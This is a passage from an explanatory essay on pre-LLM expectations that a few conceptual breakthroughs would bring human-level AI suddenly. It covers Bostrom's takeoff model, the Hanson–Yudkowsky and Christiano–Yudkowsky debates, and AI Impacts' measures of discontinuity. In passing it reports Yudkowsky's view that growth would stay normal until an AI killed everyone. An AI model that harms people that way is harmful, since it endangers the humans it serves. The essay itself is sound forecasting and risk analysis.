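# The expectation that a few conceptual breakthroughs would suddenly bring human-level AI

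## The claim and its parts

Before large language models, several well-known writers on the risks of artificial intelligence expected human-level AI to require a few more conceptual breakthroughs, and thought it might arrive suddenly after the last one. The main texts are *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, and *Human Compatible* (2019), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Human-level AI means a system that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can do. A conceptual breakthrough means a new idea about how to build AI, as distinct from more computing power, more data or better engineering of known methods.

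The hope for a single key to intelligence is about as old as the field of AI. In a 2012 discussion on his blog, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two of AI's founders, largely shared this hope, and that it fed their disdain for statistical methods that need huge amounts of computing power and text. Aaronson doubted that such a key existed, but he thought Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, believed in one. A reader objected that Yudkowsky did not, and Aaronson stood by his reading. Someone then quoted Yudkowsky's line that "Architecture is mostly about deep insights," which refers to several insights and is therefore a weaker claim than belief in a single key.

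### Number, date and jump

The expectation combines three claims: only a few ideas are missing, nobody can predict when researchers will find them, and capability will jump when they find the last one. People often argue for one of these claims and assume the other two.

The claim says that few ideas are missing, that their arrival is hard to predict, and that progress will jump, and each of these can be true without the other two. If AI lacks only one idea, and a laboratory already has it working on small problems with two years of routine engineering to go, then few ideas are missing. But the date is easy to forecast, and there is no jump if the early versions are weak and improve with each release. If AI instead lacks two hundred ideas, each good for a slight gain and dependent on brain research whose pace nobody can foresee, then the date is unpredictable, but the missing ideas are many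 and progress is gradual. A suspension bridge is an example of a jump without the other two. It has thousands of parts and an opening day that everyone knows years ahead, but it carries no traffic until the last piece of deck is in place.

People have reasons to hold these claims together, though. Many small discoveries average out into a trend that a forecaster can extend, but one or two large ones don't, so the date is harder to predict if only a few are needed. The link between few breakthroughs and a sudden jump needs more argument. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for lessons about AI, gives the reasoning under the name "one algorithm" in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly another name for human-level AI.) If a technology is simple, inventors reach it in a few steps,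 and if it is also valuable, each step must be big. The group finds this argument weak because society has invented many simple things, yet large jumps have been rare. It also points out that the one algorithm might already exist, in which case the remaining task is mostly to gather enough hardware to run it.

For a few breakthroughs to bring human-level AI suddenly, the other parts of the system must already be in place, and they must be nearly useless without the missing ones. The claim that only a few ideas are missing does not establish either condition.

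The number of breakthroughs depends on whether one counts only the main idea or also the tricks needed to make it work. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes the psychologist Jon Cohen calling backpropagation, a technique from a 1986 paper, the basis of "literally everything" in deep learning. By that count, modern AI rests on one idea. But *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how programmers had to learn many tricks before training worked on networks with several layers, such as choosing starting values that would keep the numbers from growing too large.

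Neither main author asserts all three claims. Russell writes that "several breakthroughs" have to come first and that breakthroughs are notoriously hard to predict, which covers number and date. Bostrom treats a jump from one last insight as a possibility. He is even less definite about number, suggesting in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that "perhaps there are a few more basic principles" to discover about the brain before programmers could put together a rough imitation of it. The same article lists routes that need less insight. Massive hardware could to some extent replace mathematical understanding, and copying a particular brain into software would take very sophisticated technology "but no new deep theoretical breakthrough". He professes no strong opinion about dates for any of these routes, so his uncertainty about timing does not come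 only from missing ideas.

### Up to human level, and beyond it

AI might jump to human level from well below it. Separately, AI might reach human level, whether suddenly or gradually, and then far surpass it in a short period usually called takeoff. Bostrom writes mostly about takeoff, while Russell writes mostly about how AI would reach human level.

*Superintelligence 6* is a reading-group summary of the chapter in which Bostrom argues that progress beyond human-level AI would be fast. It gives the chapter's question as how long after a human-level machine exists some machine will become radically superintelligent. In the book, Bostrom compares AI to a train that does not stop at "Humanville Station". Years earlier, in a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) had treated progress to human-level AI separately from progress beyond it. He wrote that human-level AI might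 take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that nobody was in a position to know which. The step from there to superintelligence was "likely to be much quicker", and in one type of scenario it would take weeks or hours.

Russell distinguishes less sharply between human-level and superhuman AI. In the book, he says the missing breakthroughs are needed for "superhuman intelligence"; in an interview, getAbstract's *Access to Much Greater Intelligence Will Be a Step-Change in Our Civilization*, he says they are needed for human-level AI and "can happen overnight". He comes closest to predicting a jump in capability in Ford's book of interviews, *Architects of Intelligence*, where he says that an AGI past kindergarten reading level "will shoot beyond anything that any human being has ever done". He attributes part of this to the size of the knowledge base such a system would have,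 since a machine that can really read can read everything.

A fast takeoff also differs in mechanism from a sudden jump to human-level AI, because it usually depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better ones. AI Impacts notes that such a loop is not strictly a jump, since each step is only a little faster than the one before, though it could look much like one from the outside. So AI might approach human level gradually and then take off, or leap to human level and stay near there for years.

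The word "continuous" is confusing here because people take it to mean "slow". Paul Christiano, an AI researcher quoted in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, uses it to mean that before incredibly powerful AI there will be AI that is "merely very powerful". He expects a gap of years between the two, but progress would still be continuous by his definition if the gap were short.

Human level is also a vague threshold. Bostrom's definition requires common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. The expert survey he cites in The Conversation defines it as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Under either definition, a machine has to be good enough at its worst relevant skill, and by then it will probably be far better than people at some others. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars,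 which might be much better than humans at noticing bicycles by the time they are safe enough to drive everywhere.

### Some machine learning vocabulary

A **neural network** is a large mathematical function that turns numbers into other numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called **parameters**, adds up the results and passes them on. Large networks have billions of parameters. *Future of AI*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, describes deep learning models, which are networks with many layers, as big curves fitted to data. Fitting, or training, means running examples through the network and adjusting every parameter in the direction that reduces the error, which is calculated by a method called backpropagation. Bostrom mentions a network trained on sonar signals that distinguished between submarines, mines and sea life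 better than human experts did.

A **token** is a piece of text, often a word or part of a word. Language models process and produce text as a sequence of tokens. Most of them use a network design called the **transformer**, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. For each token, the network calculates how relevant the other tokens available to it in the passage are, and mixes in information from them in proportion. During training it can do this for all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits hardware that performs many calculations in parallel.

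**Pretraining** is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Its error, or loss, at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, so a probability of 0.2 gives a loss of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct next token is already in it. The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun, quoted in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, said AI would not reach "the next level" until researchers had worked out how to reproduce in machines a broader form of learning by prediction, based on observation. He was thinking of how babies learn that objects fall, so success with text meets his condition only in part.

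**Reinforcement learning** trains a system on its own attempts instead of a fixed text. A program or a person scores each attempt, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can reflect a win in a board game or, for a language model, a correct answer to a mathematics problem. **Scaling** means improving a model with more parameters, data and computing power while keeping the method largely the same, for example by making a transformer, which was itself a new idea, ten times larger.

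### What counts as a jump

Almost any advance looks sudden to somebody, so the claim about a jump needs a yardstick. AI Impacts measures an advance by how many years of earlier progress it is worth, on a stated measure. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* works through a case. A record stands at 600 units and has been rising by two units a year. Five years later a new device reaches 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have passed, so the jump is worth 95 years. In symbols,

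$$J = \frac{v_1 - v_0}{r} - (t_1 - t_0)$$

where $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the old and new records, $t_0$ and $t_1$ their dates, and $r$ the past rate of progress. When a measure grows by doubling, as many in AI do, one counts doublings. If a score has doubled every six months, and a new model beats a two-month-old record by a factor of eight, that is three doublings, or eighteen months of progress, less the two months that passed: a jump of sixteen months.

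AI Impacts calls a jump substantial if it is worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it is worth more than a hundred. The 2007 improvement in chess programs, worth a bit over five years, is too small to count as substantial. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020), the group's wider survey of technology, found ten events that were clearly worth more than a century on at least one interesting measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The researchers looked specifically for sudden cases, so the true frequency is presumably lower than these counts suggest. A ten-year threshold is too coarse for AI today. The best systems are overtaken within months, and a single idea worth two years of ordinary progress would be a very big event, so it is more useful to measure jumps in months.

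Identifying a jump in progress depends as much on the earlier trend as on the new data point. Scientific American reports that METR, an independent group that tests AI models, found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could sustain tasks of around two hours and 42 minutes, against a few minutes for GPT-4. The magazine calls this "a huge leap", and newer models have since gone further. But GPT-4 came out more than two and a half years before GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with many models in between. The increase over that period shows a fast trend, and finding a jump would require comparing each model with the one just before it. If the trend becomes steeper, AI Impacts generally starts a new trend line at the third point, so that later progress at the new pace is not counted as a series of jumps.

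The choice of measure can also affect the size of a jump. The cotton gin, a machine that removes seeds from cotton, changed how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, the cost of cleaning it and the number of injuries, and each of these could show a different jump. AI Impacts excludes cases where a measure rises from zero, because the first scooter of any brand would otherwise count as infinitely many years of progress in the number of scooters of that brand.

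A sudden discovery, a sudden rise on some measure and a sudden effect on the world can come many years apart. Russell's favourite example is the discovery of the nuclear chain reaction. On 11 September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the prospect of atomic power as "moonshine". The next morning Leo Szilard read a report of the speech, went for a walk and thought of the chain reaction. The example shows how hard it can be to predict the date of a discovery, but it doesn't show a jump in capability, because nobody could yet release a useful amount of energy and the first bombs came twelve years later. Backpropagation took even longer to have large effects, from 1986 until the 2010s.

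The bombs did produce a jump in explosive power per unit of mass, but AI Impacts could find no obvious jump in cost-effectiveness. It gives a general reason to expect this pattern. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres a second, manufacturers would put effort into reaching that speed until the fast gun cost nearly a hundred times more to produce. Bullet speed could then jump with little change in cost-effectiveness.

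The ease of copying software changes this less than one might think. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers in days with little effect, because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. AI Impacts allows that human-level software could spread abruptly if it appeared in a world that had nothing close to it. But the jump in capability would have come first, and copying would only amplify it.

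## 2008 to 2018: one last idea and a leap

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Many of the arguments about a sudden leap in AI go back to a blog debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and later material, including a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011. Yudkowsky called the leap "foom". He expected a "fast, local increase in capability" (quoted from the book in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*), and by fast he meant weeks or hours. He thought the AI would end up far smarter than anything else around and would soon deliver technology that would take people decades to develop.

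In the usual version of this story, a small team builds a system that needs very little computing power. The later essay *Foom & Doom 1* uses the phrase "brain in a box in a basement" for this. A small team fits Yudkowsky's belief that designing a mind mostly takes deep insights. A handful of people can have a few insights that everyone else lacks, but they can't do the work of a whole industry.

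Yudkowsky put even more weight on the feedback loop that would follow the insights, once AI could build better AI. In *Hard Takeoff*, one of his posts in the debate, he doubted that anyone could predict the resulting curve mathematically. Real life would include "all sorts of discrete jumps, bottlenecks, bonanzas, insights", and the feedback would amplify even small bumps. His account therefore includes both a jump from new ideas and a feedback loop, and an argument against one may not refute the other.

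Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. People can use tools to improve other tools in a loop, where tool A helps improve B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. If the loop is short and the help is strong, the whole set can improve quickly. UberTool thinks it has found an exceptionally good set, and it plans to keep improving the set in secret until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, no more than three such bursts of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed how fast the world economy grows.

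The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve one another, and he then led a skilled team on the project for years. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed a few key insights. He doubted that even travelling through time to see a demonstration of modern tools would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users.

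The time-travel case tests the idea of a last breakthrough well, because a demonstration would have given Engelbart the main ideas without the details. If the main ideas are most of what matters, he should have gotten far ahead of everyone after he returned, but Hanson thought he would still have been stuck.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop was too weak. Engelbart's tools may have made his programmers more productive, but they did not give them better brains. Yudkowsky proposed a factor called recursivity, which is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought that recursivity, together with the tendency of early wins to lead to later ones, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart hadn't.

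Hanson listed conditions that let the best competitor get far ahead of the rest. One was "lumpy design", in which quality depends more on a few crucial choices than on many small ones. Competitors stay closer together when information leaks, when they share standards, and when they buy inputs from one another, because the winner's gains then also benefit the competitors that supply it. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, but the two disagreed about how lumpy intelligence is. Hanson also thought that success had been shared much more widely in farming and industry than at the origin of life, when one form seems to have eliminated all others. He attributed the change mainly to information leaking more easily.

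*How Different AGI Software*, a later post on Hanson's blog, states the condition for a local leap more exactly. Past software innovations show how general such innovations are, what they cost, how much they are worth and how widely teams share them. If the innovations behind human-level AI follow the same pattern, a great many teams will build it together and none will be far ahead. For a local leap to happen, small teams that share little must somehow find innovations that are much more general and much lumpier than past ones.

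Hanson also thought that a lack of knowledge held machines back more than bad design did. He admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to give a computer a huge store of common knowledge. A comment under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Hanson's account of what Lenat had learned from an earlier program, which was that "architecture is overrated" and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Readers still argue about whether Hanson or Yudkowsky made the better predictions.

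### Bostrom's equation

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that a big breakthrough in AI is somewhat likely this century, but that he is not arguing that one is close or that anyone can predict its date precisely. His chapter on the speed of an intelligence explosion is about the takeoff that would follow human-level AI.

The takeoff starts at what he calls the human baseline: the abilities of a representative adult with the information and technology available in a developed country in 2014. It ends at strong superintelligence, which is vastly above the combined abilities of humanity. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He expresses the speed as a fraction:

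$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If twice as much effort goes into a system that has become half as hard to improve, its intelligence rises four times as fast. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative", since nobody has settled how to measure any of the three quantities.

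Recalcitrance can go up or down along the way. Usually people make the easiest improvements first, so the rest are harder. But some improvements make later ones easier. Bostrom compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the end is quick again because few places are left for each piece.

Optimization power can also change. Some of it comes from the people on the project, some from researchers elsewhere, and some from the system itself. Bostrom expects people to work harder, hire more researchers and buy more computers once the system looks promising. At some point, which he calls the crossover, the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does.

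He works through a case in which outside effort is a constant $c$ and recalcitrance falls as intelligence $I$ rises, so that recalcitrance equals $1/I$. Before the system contributes anything much, this gives

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c}{1/I} = cI$$

which is ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom supposes that intelligence doubles every 18 months in this phase. He then adds the system's own effort and sets it equal to its intelligence:

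$$\frac{dI}{dt} = (c + I)\,I$$

At the crossover $I$ equals $c$, so the total effort is twice what it was. Solving the equation gives the number of months from the crossover to any higher level of intelligence:

$$t = 18\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{2I}{I + c}\right)$$

The next three doublings take about 7.5, 4.7 and 2.7 months. Intelligence has grown a thousandfold by just before month 18, when the formula goes to infinity. Bostrom notes that a real system would run into physical limits.

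This curve has no jump and doesn't depend on a missing idea, so someone could accept this model of takeoff while rejecting everything Bostrom wrote about a last insight. The model's weak point is its assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is constant and the system does all the work of improving itself, growth stays exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the system's extra effort only cancels the extra difficulty, and growth is linear. Bostrom himself says that the shape of the recalcitrance curve around human level "is not yet well characterized".

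### The insight that everyone missed

Bostrom thinks human-level AI might arrive with less warning than a computer copy of a human brain would. A team that had copied an insect's brain could make a decent guess at how much harder a human one would be. AI research may have no such milestone. It might look "lost in dense jungle until an unexpected breakthrough reveals the finishing line" a few steps away.

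On the next page, Bostrom describes the scenario that people remember, in which human-level AI is late because programmers have long missed one key insight. When they find it, he writes, the AI might "leapfrog from below to radically above human level without even touching the intermediary rungs". He offers this in a single sentence, as an example of when recalcitrance could be extremely low, and doesn't say how likely it is or what the insight might be. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, a much later article about forecasting models, describes the same possibility as an insight that turns "mere brute-force pattern matchers" into "true intelligence".

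Bostrom's next example is less dramatic and perhaps easier to believe. An AI has one part with special techniques for particular problems and another part that reasons about anything. Say the specialized part scores 60 on some test, while the general part starts at 10 and gains ten points a month. If the AI always uses whichever part is better, its score stays at 60 for five months, and it seems to have stopped improving. Then the score starts rising by ten points a month. The curve bends sharply but doesn't jump, because the general part was improving at the same rate all along. A developer who tested that part by itself would have expected the rise.

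The chapter also quotes Yudkowsky on a jump that is partly an illusion, in which steady progress looks sudden because people care most about differences between humans. People think of the "village idiot" and Einstein as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, but they are nearly at the same point on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees. An AI could move steadily past the mouse and the chimpanzee while everyone still called it dumb, then cross the small remaining gap in a month.

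A leap to far above human level needs more than a missing piece, which might only bring the system up to roughly human level. The rest could come from an overhang, a resource that already exists and that a new method could use at once. Bostrom's first example is text. In 2014 a research program called TextRunner could extract simple facts from 500 million web pages, without understanding them as a person does. He imagines a distant descendant that reads at a similar speed but with the understanding of a ten-year-old. It thinks much faster than an adult but knows much less, so it might be about human level overall. In his scenario, it has read and mastered the whole Library of Congress a few weeks later.

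That example reverses Lenat's lesson. Hanson expected slow progress because someone has to supply all the knowledge a machine lacks, but Bostrom thought progress could be fast because a machine that learned to read could acquire that knowledge in weeks.

Hardware can be an overhang too. If the first human-level program runs on a personal computer, a project could run it on thousands of times as much hardware for a million dollars. If it needs a supercomputer, the same increase would cost far more. Custom chips might add another factor of ten or a hundred. Bostrom also mentions an overhang of algorithms, meaning improvements that people have already designed and could just add, but he thinks this is less likely.

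An overhang exists only if the resource goes unused until AI reaches human level. For text, Bostrom says the AI must reach that level without having had access to it or without having been able to digest it. At the end of the chapter, he allows that the first human-level machine might come from a large project with expensive supercomputers that nobody could cheaply expand. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff "looks more likely" but that a slow one "cannot be excluded".

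### A task that needs five abilities

The leap in Bostrom's scenario is easiest to understand with some arithmetic. Suppose that a task needs five abilities, that a system fails if any of them fails, and that the failures are independent. The chance of success is then the product of the five reliabilities. With four abilities at 0.95 and one at 0.10, it is

$$0.95^4 \times 0.10 \approx 0.08$$

Raising the last ability to 0.95 gives

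$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

So one improvement raises the system's success rate from 8% to 77%. The four good abilities were already most of what the system needed, even though they had looked almost worthless before the improvement. At two percentage points a year, the same gain would have taken almost 35 years.

The same improvement has a much smaller effect if the abilities don't depend on each other, as in a test that has five separate parts with equal marks, one for each ability.

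| Reliability of the fifth ability | Success when the task needs all five | Average mark when the five count separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 8% | 78% |
| 0.30 | 24% | 82% |
| 0.50 | 41% | 86% |
| 0.70 | 57% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 95% |

The middle column also shows that if the last ability arrives in stages, success rises from 8% to 24%, 41%, 57% and then 77%. If each stage takes a year, nobody will call that a leap. A leap happens only if the abilities depend on each other and the last one arrives all at once. Bostrom assumes both in his sentence about the key insight.

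The other four abilities must also be good already. If each is at 0.50, raising the fifth from 0.10 to 0.95 only increases the success rate from under 1% to about 6%.

Tasks that use the same ability repeatedly, however, help the case for suddenness. If a task needs an ability ten times in a row, raising its reliability from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the task's success rate from 11% to 60%. A steady improvement in the ability can therefore look rather abrupt to someone who only watches long tasks.

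None of this gets a system past 100%. It would end up far above human level only if it were already far better than people at the other things when the last ability arrived, for example because it read and calculated a thousand times faster. Bostrom's overhangs matter so much to his argument because they could make a system superhuman even if the last ability were merely adequate.

### Would the rest be waiting?

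A participant in an online reading group on Bostrom's book objected to the idea that AI might be waiting on one key insight. People could find one crucial idea after everything else is in place, the participant wrote, but this seems to happen rarely on a large scale, and the same could be said of any project, not just one involving intelligence. In the same chapter, Bostrom finds that progress in making people smarter through drugs and genetic selection would probably be slow, though a missing insight could be holding those methods back too. The historical record of jumps in technology could help show how rare such cases are.

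The group had similar doubts about overhangs. A machine that can read very fast with human understanding must have learned to read somehow, and it would probably have read most of the internet while it was still bad at reading. Similarly, if hardware is cheap and helps, a project will presumably buy a lot of it before its AI reaches human level. Another participant suggested that an overhang might still be possible if machines below some level can't really read at all, and the right method is so different from earlier ones that it doesn't work until suddenly it does. But he saw that one would then need a reason to expect such a method.

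When Bostrom's book came out, Hanson objected that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, and that people are good at them because evolution has given them brains full of useful, well-tested modules. A system that performs well across a wide range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To get far ahead, one project would have to make much better versions of that many modules while the rest of the world was also trying as hard as it could. He thought this would take far more innovation than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could manage.

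He had also worked in AI for nine years, until the early 1990s, and had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture make a huge difference over another. Getting lots of details right mattered more. He compared the fear of a single superintelligent project to a person in the year 1000 hearing that something called industry is coming and will involve iron and coal. That person might imagine a blacksmith who forges an industry and waves it about in the town square, but industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people in thousands of places.

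Bostrom partly answers this in the same chapter. The rest of the world may have far more research ability than one project, but most of it isn't working on that project's system. The Manhattan Project even brought a very large fraction of the world's best physicists to one place. This explains how one system could receive more effort than any other, but not how the project could keep improving its software faster than everyone else combined, which is what Hanson doubted. If the feedback loop works almost as well outside the project as inside it, other projects will speed up too, and none will get far ahead.

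Hanson did accept that in one case, a working copy of a human brain, the effect might be sudden, because a copy that almost works isn't very useful. This fits the middle column of the table, where one bad part ruins the whole. He did not think that ordinary AI software was like this.

Yudkowsky's best evidence on the other side is the human brain. Human and chimpanzee brains are similar, and there was too little time for separate modules for physics, chemistry and metallurgy to evolve, so a fairly small change must have made human brains useful for all of them. He argued in 2021 that this is evidence about what designs are possible, whether or not AI researchers follow the same path. In a scenario he insisted was only an illustration, chimpanzees already have perception, a library of concepts, and memory for events and skills, and evolution produced humans by adding some ability to reflect.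 An AI team that put together the same pieces could then make the system a hundred times larger by using a hundred times as many chips.

This is a serious argument, and about the most concrete version in the debate of the idea that one last ability is missing. But it rests on a single case, and the small change in that case took place over a long time. Hanson read the case differently. He thought human modules differed from those of other primates just enough to let people pass innovations on to each other, and that the culture they accumulated accounted for the rest of the human advantage.

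### The slightly worse version

Hanson doubted that one project could get far ahead of the world. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, also argued for gradual progress, but for a different reason. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to work out how to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would produce almost as much economic growth and military power, so the world would already be radically different by the time the incredibly intelligent AI arrived.

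He made this view testable. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected a complete four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year. At 3.5% a year, close to the recent rate, doubling takes 20 years. So people would live through several years of faster growth than any large economy has known before the fastest growth began. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

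Christiano expects gradual progress, but he thinks weaker AI will have large effects earlier than most believers in a sudden leap expect. He also accepts the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Once AI has made the whole field twice as fast, doubling the speed again might take six months, then three months, and so on. But he rejects the idea that AI will jump from no useful effect to an enormous one. In the table's terms, he expects people to build and sell the versions with 24% and 41% success before anyone reaches 77%.

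Yudkowsky went through the essay in September 2021, then argued about it with Christiano for hours on a chat server. He agreed that a technology nearly always has an earlier version. An hour before physicists in Chicago had the first nuclear reactor that could sustain a chain reaction, they had one that almost could. But he argued that an earlier version with 95% of the technology need not have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. No cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have most of what is in a human brain but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon.

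He used the reactor to show how this works. Each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, and some of these go on to split other atoms. The outcome depends on how many neutrons each one leads to, on average, in the next round. If the average is 0.999, a million neutrons shrink to about 45 after ten thousand rounds, but if it is 1.001, they grow to about 22 billion. A 0.2% difference in the average therefore changes the output by a factor of several hundred million. If an AI's ability to improve itself has a similar threshold, a smooth improvement in its design could still have a sudden result.

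Christiano answered that earlier versions matter in feedback loops too. If the final system could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have gone first. He also expected AI to overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are and doubling its abilities takes something like a year. He saw no reason for this to happen only once doubling took seconds.

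The reactor example is a fair reply to the claim that smooth inputs always give smooth outputs. It is weaker as a prediction about AI, because somebody still has to show that AI has such a threshold and that useful systems don't exist below it. A programming assistant, for example, can be worth paying for even if it makes mistakes, whereas a reactor just below the threshold produces almost no power.

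The argument about economic growth mostly ended in confusion because Yudkowsky did not expect weaker AI to double the economy, even if it was very capable. He thought regulation and bureaucracy would get in the way. He said that designing a vaccine already took about a day, and the rest of the time went on getting permission to sell it. He expected growth to stay around its usual rate until an AI killed everyone. So normal economic growth is not evidence against his view, and it wouldn't show that AI had failed to improve.

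They came closer to the question of missing ideas when they discussed money. Christiano thought that jumps happen in neglected fields. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, which beat the best human players in 2016 and 2017, looked like a leap partly because a large laboratory had taken over a problem that individual programmers had been working on. Even so, he thought the jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He expected that nobody could do this with human-level AI, because by then huge companies would have spent trillions of dollars and found all the easy improvements. A single project might well go from failure to success when its engineers learn one trick, but the best system in the world would already be using it.

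Yudkowsky thought the AI industry could be spending all its money on the wrong approaches. Before the Wright brothers flew, other people were spending far more than they were on ways to travel, but hardly any of that money went into the right kind of machine. The AI that changes everything might likewise be "a weird prototype off to one side" of a trillion-dollar industry. For Christiano to be right, he argued, it must be no secret which path leads to human-level AI, so that nobody can spend a billion dollars on it before someone else has spent a hundred million.

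The real disagreement about a last breakthrough seems to be whether researchers can see roughly what is missing. If they can, many of them will work on it, and their first attempts will be poor and then get better. If almost nobody is looking for the missing idea, competition won't make progress gradual. Which of these is true depends on whether the money going into AI is spread over enough different ideas, not on how much money there is.

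Christiano and Yudkowsky tried to find something to bet on. Christiano expected Codex, then OpenAI's new programming model, to earn perhaps less than ten million dollars a year at first and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex made no progress for five years, or if it improved massively within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano complained that a view like this could hardly turn out wrong before the end of the world. They stopped for the night without agreeing on a bet.

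## 2019: Russell's list of missing breakthroughs

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether researchers could see roughly what AI was missing. Two years before their debate, Russell had claimed that they could. His book *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (2019) describes four missing abilities: understanding language, learning cumulatively, discovering new actions and managing one's own thinking.

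Russell doesn't think money alone will supply the breakthroughs, whether it is spent on engineers, data or computers. Some futurists drew charts of when computers would match a mouse brain or a human brain. On page 78 Russell calls these charts meaningless, because faster machines "just give you the wrong answer more quickly". He imagines a team of the world's leading experts with unlimited resources combining all of AI's best ideas into one system. He predicts that the system would fail in the real world because it wouldn't understand what was going on or foresee the results of its own actions. He made his list by asking how such a system would fail.

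### Language and common sense

People get most of their knowledge from other people, through language, and even single words carry some of it. The word "copper" picks out atoms that share a density, a melting point and many practical uses, so anyone who has the word can learn general facts about copper. There is almost nothing to learn about an equally large collection of atoms chosen at random, which Russell calls "arglebarglium". A machine that really understood language would start with all the useful concepts people have found, and could skip tens of thousands of years of learning.

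Russell thought the systems of 2019 could extract simple facts from clear sentences and not much more. His example is Watson, the IBM system that beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011 but couldn't answer questions that needed a long chain of reasoning across several sources. Even a school test for ten-year-olds was hard for machines. One question asks whether gravel, sand, blacktop or grass is the best surface for a roller-skate race. To answer it, a machine has to know that people wear the skates, that they skate on the surface, and what makes a surface good for racing. Russell adds that the answer might change if the planners wanted the skaters to suffer.

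Reading requires prior knowledge, most of which comes from reading. NELL, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to get around this problem by learning some facts from the web and using them to read more. Between 2010 and 2018 it collected over 120 million beliefs, but it had confidence in only 3% of them, and people had to keep removing false ones, such as the belief that Nepal is also known as the United States.

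A process like this can make a system's knowledge much worse or much better, depending on how the system handles mistakes. Suppose that 90% of its beliefs are true and that each new belief depends on three old ones. Only 73% of the new beliefs then rest entirely on true ones, and repeating the process lowers the figure to 39% and then 6%. If the system instead compares three independent sources, each right 90% of the time, and goes with the majority, it will be right 97% of the time. Three independent sources that are each right 97% of the time would raise that to 99.8%.

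Russell suspects that "there may be no single breakthrough" that would turn the downward spiral into an upward one (p. 81). He suggests giving the system more initial hand-written knowledge, representing facts in more detail and handling uncertainty better. That sounds more like years of steady work than a missing insight, so language is an odd first item on a list of breakthroughs.

He also suggests a test in which a system reads every available document up to the end of 1973 and judges, with explanations, how the Watergate impeachment process against President Nixon would probably turn out. Later history books report that Nixon resigned, so a fair test of a system that has read them needs a case whose outcome it has not read about. People should be able to check the reasons for the system's forecast against the documents.

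### Cumulative learning

On 14 September 2015 LIGO, an observatory with detectors in Washington State and Louisiana, detected gravitational waves from two black holes that had merged 1.4 billion years earlier. The waves stretched and squeezed space by about one part in 2.5 sextillion, which is like changing the distance to the nearest star beyond the Sun by the width of a hair. The scientists recognised the signal because they had used Einstein's general relativity to predict its shape.

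The scientists who made this discovery needed concepts such as mass, electric fields and lasers, and the people who came up with those concepts had needed earlier ones. In principle, one could describe the discovery as a single calculation from everything people have ever seen and heard to a hypothesis about the numbers on LIGO's screens. Russell thinks such a calculation would be the ultimate success for deep learning with big data and big networks, but he writes that "it cannot be done" (p. 83).

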